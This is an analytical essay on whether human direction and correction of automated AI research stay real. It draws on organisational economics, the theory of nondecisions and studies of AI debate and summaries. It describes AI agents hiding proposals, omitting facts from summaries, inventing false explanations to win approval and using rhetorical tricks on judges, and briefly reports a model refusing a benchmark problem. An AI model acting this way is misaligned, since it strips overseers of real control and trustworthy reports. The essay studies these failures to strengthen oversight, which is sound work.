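People at the leading laboratories still decide, at least formally, which metrics are worth improving. OpenAI writes that people there still set the priorities, choose which ideas and results deserve more work, and have the final say on scaling, pausing and deploying its systems. They could keep all of those rights and still lose control of the research direction. If AI agents both draw up the options and report which one looks best, the staff may only be approving the agents' choice.

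### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied this problem in human organisations. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. When subordinates know more than their superiors, they can hold real authority while their superiors keep only formal authority. Top executives, for instance, often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions send them.

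Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent who works for her. They can carry out one project, or none, from a list of at least three. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and each party would find at least one so bad that neither wants to pick blindly. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e. Each can raise that probability with more effort.

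An informed principal picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth b to him and, on average, αB to her. The number α is above 0 and at most 1, and it measures how well his choice serves her. She accepts, because she expects to gain something and might do worse by choosing for herself. Likewise, the agent gets βb on average when the principal carries out her favourite. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The expected payoffs are:

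Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of her effort

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − cost of his effort

The agent has real authority when he is informed and the principal isn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose e is 0.9. If the principal is informed 80 per cent of the time, the agent has real authority over 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the decisions. If she takes on too much work and E falls to 0.1, his share rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. She can still overrule him, but she seldom has enough information to see a reason to.

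How much this harms her depends on α. The table gives her expected payoff when B is 100 and e is 0.9, leaving out the cost of her effort.

| Agreement of interests | E = 0.8 | E = 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 96.2 | 82.9 | 13.3 |
| α = 0.2 | 83.6 | 26.2 | 57.4 |

A principal loses little when her agent's goals are close to her own, and the effort she saves may leave her better off overall. But when α is 0.2, she loses more than two thirds of her payoff.

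She also has less reason to investigate the more she trusts the agent. In the model, the value to her of a small increase in E is proportional to (1 − αe)B, which is 19 when α is 0.9 and 82 when it is 0.2. Aghion and Tirole take α as given, but a laboratory has to estimate it. If people believe α is 0.9 when it is 0.2, they will investigate far too little. The recommendations may not reveal the mistake, because even someone who can verify the recommended project's value doesn't see what the others would have been worth.

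The value of α can be low even if an AI agent has no secret ambitions. If training has left the agent with a habit of recommending projects whose results are easy to score, that habit affects the principal the same way a private interest would.

Part of the model doesn't carry over so well to AI. Aghion and Tirole find that overloading the principal can help, because a human agent works harder to find good projects when he expects her to overrule him less often. They conclude that a firm should always give its managers somewhat more subordinates than supervision alone would justify. An automated researcher presumably searches as hard as its instructions and computing budget allow, whether or not people will overrule it. A laboratory that overloads its directors would then lose control without gaining the extra initiative.

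The model also assumes that the agent's favourite project is, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing, but some AI research could be worse than nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a list of projects that includes a harmful one. If the agent can prove which project is harmful, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. The right to decide is then worth something even to an uninformed principal, but only if she can verify the agent's proof.

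Corrigibility matters when the agent decides whether to keep the principal informed. A self-interested agent gains from sharing what he already knows with her only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.9, he stays quiet unless her favourite project gives him more than 90 per cent of what his own would. Narrow corrigibility doesn't change this. It only guarantees that the agent lets her overrule him, which is already an assumption of the model. A broadly corrigible AI would keep her informed even when she might then choose a different project, and so would raise E.

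### What never reaches the agenda

In the model, an informed principal sees every project, but a director who reads a shortlist may understand everything on it and still know nothing about the projects the AI left off.

Political scientists had a similar argument about American cities. Robert Dahl had studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, and judged people influential if they successfully initiated proposals. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses the power to keep an awkward issue from coming up for decision. Steven Lukes went further in 1974, arguing that the least visible kind of power shapes what people want, so that it never occurs to them to ask for anything else.

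Bachrach and Baratz called the choices that never come up "nondecisions". Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the term covers both covert control and a general bias in how a community works. A laboratory needs to distinguish the two. A scheming agent that hides proposals exercises covert control, and investigators might catch it. An honest agent may find some kinds of proposal more promising because its training data contained so many of them, in which case investigators looking for a culprit would find none.

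Suppose agents write 200 research proposals, an AI cuts them to three, and the director picks one. Each bit of selection halves the options, so narrowing 200 proposals to one takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The AI's cut to three accounts for log₂ (200/3), or about 6.1 bits. The director makes the final decision but contributes only about a fifth of the selection.

Even a fifth may be an overestimate. If two of the three proposals are plainly weaker, the AI may be able to predict her choice. If it is 90 per cent sure that she will take the strongest, and gives each of the others a 5 per cent chance, her decision resolves only about 0.6 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1.6 if all three were equally likely.

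But bits measure how much someone narrows the options, and some narrowing is trivial. If 190 of the proposals are so unworkable that any competent person would discard them, the AI has mostly saved the director some reading. The real choice is among the remaining ten, where the AI contributes 1.7 bits and she contributes 1.6. It also matters how closely the AI's interests agree with hers. Her favourite is always on the shortlist if the AI ranks proposals exactly as she would, but has only a 3 in 200 chance of being there if the AI's ranking is unrelated to hers.

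She can check this without reading everything by asking for a random sample of ten of the 197 rejected proposals with each shortlist. If she would prefer ten of the rejected proposals to the one she picked, her sample has about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Over four such shortlists, the chance of seeing at least one is about 88 per cent. This works only if she can recognise a good proposal.

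Some of an AI's shortlist may depend on the order in which it was given the proposals rather than on anyone's preferences, including its own. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that swapping the order of two candidates changes many models' answers, so it counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it in both orders. A laboratory could similarly run its shortlisting twice, the second time with the proposals in reverse order, and have a person read the ones that make the list only once.

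### Who plans and who executes

OpenAI says people still choose the research direction, and its evidence is that high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of what its coding agents write. Fortune (2026) describes this as a minimal share of the work researchers hand off, but OpenAI counted tokens, and an important decision can be short. If an agent writes a million tokens of code and a 500-token recommendation about what to try next, planning makes up 0.05 per cent of its output, even if the researchers follow the recommendation exactly. The figure is some evidence that researchers don't ask agents for many long strategy documents, but it is weak evidence about who shapes the strategy.

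Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session, labelled each as planning or execution, and attributed it to Claude or to the user. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

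Claude made about 30 per cent of the planning decisions even when a person was present and typing. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per instruction. It took about 16 when it made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and about eight when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

People who hand over a lot of work may still know the subject well. Sessions that the classifier rated as expert had about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output per instruction, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices, and they were more likely to succeed. Experts can apparently give instructions that keep an agent usefully busy for longer, but they also leave more choices to Claude between instructions.

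The study has limits as evidence about laboratories. Its users came from many occupations, not just AI research. It excluded sessions that run without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which probably look most like automated research. The averages also ignore how important each decision was, so choosing a project's goal may count no more than choosing one of its tests. And the classifier can list only decisions that leave a trace in the transcript, so it misses choices where neither Claude nor the user mentioned an alternative. Bachrach and Baratz made roughly the same criticism of studying New Haven.

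### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are much smaller than the choice of a project. After each result, somebody has to decide whether to repeat the experiment, change it or try something else. Anthropic used sessions from January to March 2026 to test how well Claude makes these decisions. In those sessions, its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing.

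The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a session off course. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

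These percentages come only from cases in which the researcher had done badly, so they don't show that Claude makes better decisions than researchers in general. On a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If a fifth of all next-step decisions were detours and the rest resembled the strong moves, Mythos Preview would have the better suggestion about 29 per cent of the time. Anthropic discloses how it selected the 129 cases and presents them mainly as a way to compare models over time.

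Another problem is that the judge had information about what happened after the researcher's choice but had to predict the results of the model's choice, which nobody carried out. The judge was also a Claude model, and may have rated suggestions that resembled its own more highly. The second set shows that the judge didn't always favour Claude, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias. With 129 cases, each percentage also has a margin of error of about eight points.

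In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided the need for a judge by running the experiments. They wrote eight new AI research problems, each with a score to improve, and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. The person or model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip.

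The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem to reach comparable scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The result covers only seven problems because the model refused the eighth. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Results like these give a laboratory a good reason to let AI choose the next experiment.

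Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems themselves and state that the benchmark doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, so its results aren't a reason to let AI choose them. The benchmark also gave participants a reliable score to aim at, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the comparison is a little unfair to the model because the experts had known how scoring worked.

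The models also didn't get their results by inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI with web access check 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and it found none with a component missing from the existing literature. The experts didn't invent anything by this standard either, so the result may reflect the problems and the time limit more than a weakness peculiar to AI.

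The strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An agent that doesn't check whether a gain was due to chance may base its next experiments on a lucky result, and the research then drifts towards whatever happened to score well.

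### What AI chooses when it picks the topic

Researchers have also asked models to choose between whole research directions. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) took 19 recent machine learning papers and extracted the future work that their authors recommended. They paired each recommendation with a plausible alternative from a similar paper and showed the resulting 80 pairs to eight models in both orders. The models chose the recommended direction both times for 45 to 67.5 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, and the alternative both times for 15 to 36 per cent. For the rest, their choice changed with the order.

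Disagreeing with the authors isn't a mistake in itself. In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' recommendation 61 per cent of the time, although each person saw a pair in only one order, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the models'. It matters more that the models often disagreed with the authors about the same papers. For 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the alternative. In several of these cases, the models preferred scaling up a method or testing how generally it works to developing or applying it. Trehan and Chopra caution that they didn't adjust for how often such alternatives were on offer, so this may not be a real preference.

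If models share preferences, letting many agents choose topics could produce less variety than their number suggests. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with papers that human researchers published in the same areas in 2026. One measure, scored from 0 to 100, is high when a proposal shares few features, such as its problem or planned approach, with the proposals most like it. The human papers scored 84 to 88, while proposals from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13 to 19 when the agents could choose their own topics.

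When the researchers assigned topics and let the agents read one another's earlier proposals, the same model scored 52 to 63. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, rose from 35–43 to 63–72. People can therefore restore much of the variety by assigning topics, which takes far less effort than reading the proposals.

More variety may not be worth much if the unusual ideas are bad. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that matched no human paper from 2026, so these were probably not brilliant ideas that researchers had overlooked. The comparison favours conventional ideas, because its standard is what researchers published in eight months. Several of the six models were also small, cheap versions, and stronger ones may do better. Still, the low ratings fit with the models' weak results on TASTE.

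Adding more agents may not improve the choice of research questions and experiments. *rTaste* (2026) describes this choice as the step that researchers have not yet delegated. In its tests, models proposed first experiments that needed few resources, working both alone and in teams. On average, the teams' proposals weren't measurably better than those of a single agent running the same model.

The largest study of AI's effect on science as a whole is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024). They examined 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in six natural sciences and used a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 that used AI. They then mapped the papers so that similar topics lay close together, and measured the area that equal samples covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63 per cent less area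 than those that didn't. The narrowing appeared in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields, and the main reason seems to be that AI is easiest to use where data are plentiful.

Science shifted toward topics with plenty of data without anyone deciding that it should. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, so each had a good reason to choose topics where AI worked. But this shift is small, and Hao and colleagues can't establish that AI caused it. Most of the period predates language models, people chose all of the topics themselves, and the study leaves out computer science, the field that matters most for automated AI research.

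Later evidence is mixed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the diversity of research topics before and after 2022. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics but fell in the health and life sciences, and fell faster there after language models arrived. In computer science it has fallen almost linearly since well before 2022, as researchers converged on deep learning, though the decline has slowed slightly since 2021. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) suggests that language models might instead increase diversity, because explaining unfamiliar terms, code and methods makes it easier for scientists to move into new fields. Language models could plausibly make individual scientists more willing to explore while steering many of them to the same topics.

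### When AI suggests the wording

A director who writes the research plan herself may still get some of her opinions from an AI, much as Lukes feared people would get theirs from the powerful. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in which people wrote about a social issue with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had biased the suggestions towards one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

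AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants in an earlier experiment with biased assistants didn't notice the bias. One of the researchers explained that writing with the assistant feels like expressing one's own thoughts with some help. That makes the influence hard to correct, because people don't look for the source of an opinion they believe they formed themselves.

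People also change their minds when they know the advice comes from an AI. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33 per cent of trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3 per cent of trials where it agreed. Working with a biased AI also made their own judgements more biased.

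None of these participants was choosing a research programme. A head of research should be harder to sway than somebody judging faces for an experiment, because she has years of experience and colleagues who will argue with her. But opinions about research priorities may not be very firm either. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement among safety researchers about proposals at 77 per cent, even after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and counting only strongly confident judgements. When experts still disagree that often, a well-phrased suggestion could change what they choose.

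The experiment with the faces could measure the AI's influence because participants answered before they saw its answer. A laboratory could do the same by asking directors to write down their priorities before they read the AI's recommendations. If the directors then switched to the AI's recommendations a third of the time, the laboratory would know how strong the influence was, but not whether it had made the priorities better or worse.

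### Does anybody choose the direction?

On one reading, people still set the direction and AI carries it out. In Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, people chose the problem and the scoring rubric, and AI agents designed every experiment. Anthropic says that, for now, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends. It also reports that working with capable models has given its employees far more ideas than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them. As long as models judge proposals poorly, laboratories have a selfish reason to leave that choice to people.

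The other reading is that thousands of next-step choices add up to a direction that nobody chose. Anthropic offers some support for this too. It argues that most AI progress is incremental, because researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and it describes everyday research as largely a chain of next-step decisions. If so, an agent that makes most of those decisions has considerable influence over the outcome, even when a person chose the starting question.

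Even a slight preference for easily measured work can displace nearly everything else in a programme. Suppose half of the programme's work has results that are easy to measure, and each month the agents give that kind of work 1.5 times as much follow-up. The first month's split is 60 to 40, which a director might accept as a sensible judgement. If the agents keep the same preference, easily measured work takes up 88 per cent of the programme after five months and 98 per cent after ten. Each choice looked reasonable, but together they nearly eliminated the other half without the director ever approving a plan to abandon it.

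This can happen without AI. Computer science was becoming less diverse long before language models could suggest research questions, and human researchers also pursue results that are easy to measure. Automated research speeds up the drift because agents get through more steps in a month. It may also make the drift more uniform, since copies of one model tend to take a programme in the same direction, without the variety that comes from researchers with different tastes.

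The shift towards easily measured work is also fairly easy to stop if someone is watching that work's share of the programme. The director can see it grow from half to most of the programme without reading any results. If she restores the even split every three months, the share never goes above 77 per cent. But she needs to have thought of dividing the work this way in advance, and to still want the work that is harder to measure when the agents' reports are full of successes from the easily measured half.

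The published evidence favours the first reading for a project's initial question. It can't settle who determines a programme's direction over a year, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the records needed. Those records would include who first proposed the projects that used the most computing power, what the shortlists left out, and how often people moved resources against an AI's recommendation.

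Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and correcting for proposals that subordinates withhold because they expect a rejection. A low count, like a high approval rate, can reflect either agreement or ignorance. To find out which, a laboratory could choose some decisions at random and give people as long as they need to investigate all the options. In the simplest version of the model, where only two projects are worth considering, α is the chance that both parties prefer the same one, so informed people would overrule a share 1 − α of the recommendations. If they overruled 20 out of 50, α would be about 0.6, give or take 0.14.

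That estimate is meaningful only if people can inform themselves when they take the time. On fuzzy questions, such as which safety research matters most, they may study every option for a month, agree with the AI, and still be wrong for the same reasons as the AI.

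## Whether correction based on AI explanations is still human correction

A director who wants to check an AI's recommendation for herself may be unable to read the work behind it, so she asks for an explanation, and an AI writes it. Bodkin and colleagues quote a statement by OpenAI's Daniel Selsam that technical staff increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". The explanation may come from the agents that did the research, another copy of the same model, or a different model. If the agents write 10,000 times what people can read, as Lermen estimates, any explanation she can read leaves out nearly all of their work.

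Suppose the agents report that a training method works and that the data are sound, and the director lets them continue. If they had reported wrong labels, she would have ordered them to rerun the experiments. She makes the decision either way, and the agents obey. But there is a simple argument that her control is human in name only:

1. The director's decision depends only on the explanation.
2. The AI determines the content of the explanation.
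3. The AI therefore determines the decision.

If a reviewer relies on explanations from the system she is supposed to correct, that system receives only the corrections its own reports prompt. It can obey all of them and be perfectly corrigible in the narrow sense. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of AI research. A laboratory could reach that point without deciding to, even while a person still signs every order.

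But the same argument would imply that a thermometer decides a patient's treatment, since it determines the number the nurse reads. It doesn't decide the treatment, because the patient's temperature determines that number. The facts about the research may determine the AI's report in the same way. The director may also ask questions, compare sources and draw on what she already knows, and then her decision doesn't depend only on the explanation. The argument does work against someone who would accept any report from an AI that could have written anything.

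### Everybody depends on testimony

People made decisions on other people's word long before AI. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is often rational. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, but had none of the evidence himself. He argued that if B has no evidence for a claim but has good reasons to think that A does, B is justified in believing it too, even if B could never collect A's evidence, judge its quality or understand it. If this were not so, Hardwig wrote, people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture came to know more. He concluded that a layman who insists on thinking for himself usually ends up with worse beliefs.

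Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Roughly 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the group knows it. If the 99 authors had withdrawn the paper because one of them reported a faulty detector, the correction would still have been theirs, although most of them would have taken their colleague's word about the fault.

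So a decision that relies on testimony isn't necessarily nominal. But B needs evidence about A, in particular that A has done the necessary work. Hardwig also accepted that a layman can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. He thought these suspicions matter more to laymen than to other experts, who can test the argument itself and detect any bias.

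An agent that reports on its own work is close to these exceptions. A patient can sensibly rely on her doctor to tell her what is wrong with her heart, but she should ask somebody else whether the doctor misdiagnosed her. Similarly, another copy of the same model is a poor choice for checking an agent's report on its own work.

### Four conditions

A decision that rests on an AI's explanation has a better claim to be the person's own if it meets four conditions:

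- Sensitivity: the explanation would have been different if the facts had been different.
- Contest: a source with other incentives can dispute the explanation.
- Spot checks: people can check randomly chosen parts of it against the raw work.
- Dissent: the person sometimes decides against it.

Sensitivity matters most, because without it the explanation carries no information. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the labels in a dataset are wrong. A summariser flags wrong labels 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when the labels are right. If it reports no problem, the chance that the labels are wrong falls to 2.3 per cent. If it flagged wrong labels only 10 per cent of the time, the same report would lower the chance only to 9.5 per cent, and the director would learn almost nothing from it. A laboratory can estimate these rates with planted errors.

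An explanation can be sensitive to the facts without describing how the AI reached its conclusion. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones and cites evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that biased its answer. A director needs a faithful explanation if she wants to correct how the agent works, but not if she only needs to know whether the labels are right.

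Having a second source challenge an AI's report protects a human reviewer against reports that suit the AI that wrote them. This protection is weak if the second source has the same incentives, for example because the laboratory trained both AIs to win the approval of the same people.

Zhang and colleagues analyse spot checks mathematically. An organiser who can't review a whole conference schedule can pick one of its J requirements at random, such as that a certain speaker is never in two rooms at once, and check it against the records. If the schedule breaks a requirement, she has at least a 1/J chance of finding out, however cleverly the AI defends the schedule. Like random audits, such checks are good at finding widespread faults but poor at finding a single one.

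Some tests are likely to catch a single error wherever it occurs in an answer. Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, and gives the answer C. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so five independent checks miss the error at most once in 32. Research conclusions can seldom be tested this way.

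People also make mistakes when they check. Someone who does each of 14 checks correctly 98 per cent of the time may reject a sound schedule up to a quarter of the time, if one failed check is enough for rejection. Checking the parts separately also may not show whether the whole is sound. In a 2020 experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their combined verdict was unreliable.

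Dissent is the hardest condition to defend. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could talk to an AI that they knew was right most of the time, and its direct answers were right for three of each person's four questions. Afterwards participants were right 71 per cent of the time, but they would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted every direct answer. The published figures imply that they got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's answer was wrong, and a wrong one in about 100 of the 576 where it was right. The 72 slightly overstates how well they corrected the AI, because in 20 of those cases the AI itself supported the right answer during the conversation.

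Overruling the AI therefore isn't valuable in itself. A director who rejects one report in ten at random also satisfies the condition, without using any judgement. For her dissent to be useful, she has to reject wrong explanations more often than right ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for measuring this. Participants judged claims about COVID-19 and then questioned an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. When the adviser argued against their judgement, 75 per cent of those who had been wrong changed their minds, compared with 51 per cent of those who had been right. The 24-point gap is a rough measure of what people's own judgement contributed, although those who started out right may simply have known more.

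### Four summarisers

A summariser could write nothing false but omit whatever it rates as unimportant. Suppose the agents change the test data halfway through a series of experiments, the summariser treats this as routine, and the director approves the series without learning of it. Checking the summary's statements against the raw work won't reveal the omission, because every statement is true. She has to pick entries from the raw logs at random and ask whether the summary should have mentioned them.

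AI reviewers may be especially weak at noticing what is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The seven errors that every model and tool missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper.

The corrections that the director bases on true reports are her own, but she can correct only what the summariser reports. She can regain some control with a standing order to report every change to the test data, important or not.

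Suppose the reviewer has two rival AI summarisers, each rewarded for showing that the other has misled her. One reports that a change to the research was harmless, and the other that it makes the results impossible to compare. She at least learns from their disagreement that there is something to decide. The correction is hers to the extent that her verdict depends on which summariser is right. If her verdict depends on which one writes better, the rivalry has only determined which AI makes the decision. If neither summariser gains by mentioning the change, she may never hear of it.

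A summariser that shares the researcher's blind spots is harder to guard against, because it isn't deceiving anyone. Suppose a copy of the model that mislabelled the dataset reads the labels and judges them correct. A third copy would probably agree, and a spot check helps only if the person checking can recognise a wrong label. No AI has taken the decision away from the director here. Neither she nor the AI has noticed the fault, as can happen in a human team with a common blind spot, so there is no correction to attribute to either of them.

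Using different models helps. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93, though Litvak didn't count false alarms. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of AI judges discuss questions after instructing some judges to hold true beliefs and others false ones. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time, so discussion among copies can reinforce a mistake. In panels that mixed several models and gave the judges different personas, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent.

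The last summariser uses bad reasons to persuade people of true conclusions. It detects from a subtle statistical pattern that the labels are wrong. Because the director wouldn't understand the statistics, it falsely tells her that a contractor mixed up two files. She then correctly orders the agents to relabel the data.

This correction is the summariser's. Her judgement added nothing, because she would have given the same order if the labels had been fine and the summariser had given her the same explanation. The false explanation also does harm later. She may relabel only the contractor's files and leave the other errors in place, or trust data from elsewhere that has the same fault. If a rival shows that the explanation is false, she may also reject the true conclusion.

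The summariser could instead have told her that the labels were wrong, that it couldn't give a reason she would understand, and that it had been right in 46 of 50 similar cases. She would have understood less about contractors and files, but she could have judged the record and decided whether to rely on it, as Hardwig's layman does. Open deference can leave a person with more control than an explanation she finds convincing, so a laboratory that always demands an understandable reason may be encouraging its AI to invent one.

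### Experiments with human judges

Researchers proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge claims they can't check alone. Two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Studies usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time.

Early results were mixed. Carro and colleagues report that short debates didn't help in 2022. In 2023, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. A 2024 study in which debaters had no such advantage found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judges answer directly. Recchia and colleagues describe another 2024 study, in which judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result. Wen and colleagues reported the same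 year that training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them more correct. Such training weakens sensitivity by making wrong answers look as good as right ones.

Later experiments favour debate over a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised people's accuracy about COVID-19 claims from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while a single adviser left it at 60.0 per cent, slightly below its starting level. Carro and colleagues tested little-known scientific and technological topics and collected 507 human judgements across all their experiments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser didn't raise it. But guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started about ten points lower than the single-adviser group.

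Skilful presentation can also win a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two AIs argue over who was guilty in short detective stories. In most debates one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. Among 369 participants, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. Only 30 per cent of participants identified the side using the trick, and they were less likely than the others to rule in its favour (48 against 63 per cent). Liu and colleagues used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

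Participants were also right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The apparent effect of speaking order is larger than that of any trick, but differences between the stories may explain part of it, because the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two.

Stronger AI may make all of this harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate. In all four, overseers succeeded less often as the AI they oversaw grew stronger.

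AI-written critiques have a similar record. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which such critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In a 2024 study of OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques, the AI did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone. Critiques can also make reviewers agree for the wrong reason. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove much, but if the critique caused the agreement, a laboratory would be wrong to count the new ratings as four independent opinions.

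In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Some had help from an AI checker, and the main analysis covers 280 sentences about which the checker was unsure. Unassisted people correctly assessed 71.3 per cent of the sentences the checker had judged correctly and 61.5 per cent of those it had misjudged. People who saw the checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict correctly assessed about 86 per cent of the first group but did significantly worse than unassisted people on the second. People who saw only the search results and quoted evidence correctly assessed 79.3 and 64.0 per cent, so evidence without a verdict helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

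In a later round, after the pool of participants had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than working alone. A laboratory that found the best format for its reviewers would therefore have to test it again a year later.

Other studies also find that AI help makes people agree with the AI more without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share who overruled wrong advice stayed about the same, at 40.0 per cent without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on questions where the AI had low confidence, its help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when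 the AI was right but did not significantly raise it when the AI was wrong.

The form of an explanation can affect how much people rely on wrong answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on the wrong ones. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that quoted the evidence and described how it supported the verdict didn't make people rely more on wrong advice. But the paper warns that an AI could be highly persuasive by choosing its evidence selectively. Researching an AI's answers online may not help people catch the wrong ones. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants became more confident in the answers after doing so, even when the answers were wrong.

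Most of these participants were paid volunteers who spent minutes on subjects they didn't know, so a research director would probably do better on questions in her own field. Carlsmith doubts that AI help could enable average online workers to evaluate new research in string theory. Directors may be in a similar position once the agents' methods go beyond what the directors know. In the meantime, a laboratory could reasonably show directors the evidence and hold back the AI's verdict until they have decided.

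### What a broadly corrigible AI has to choose

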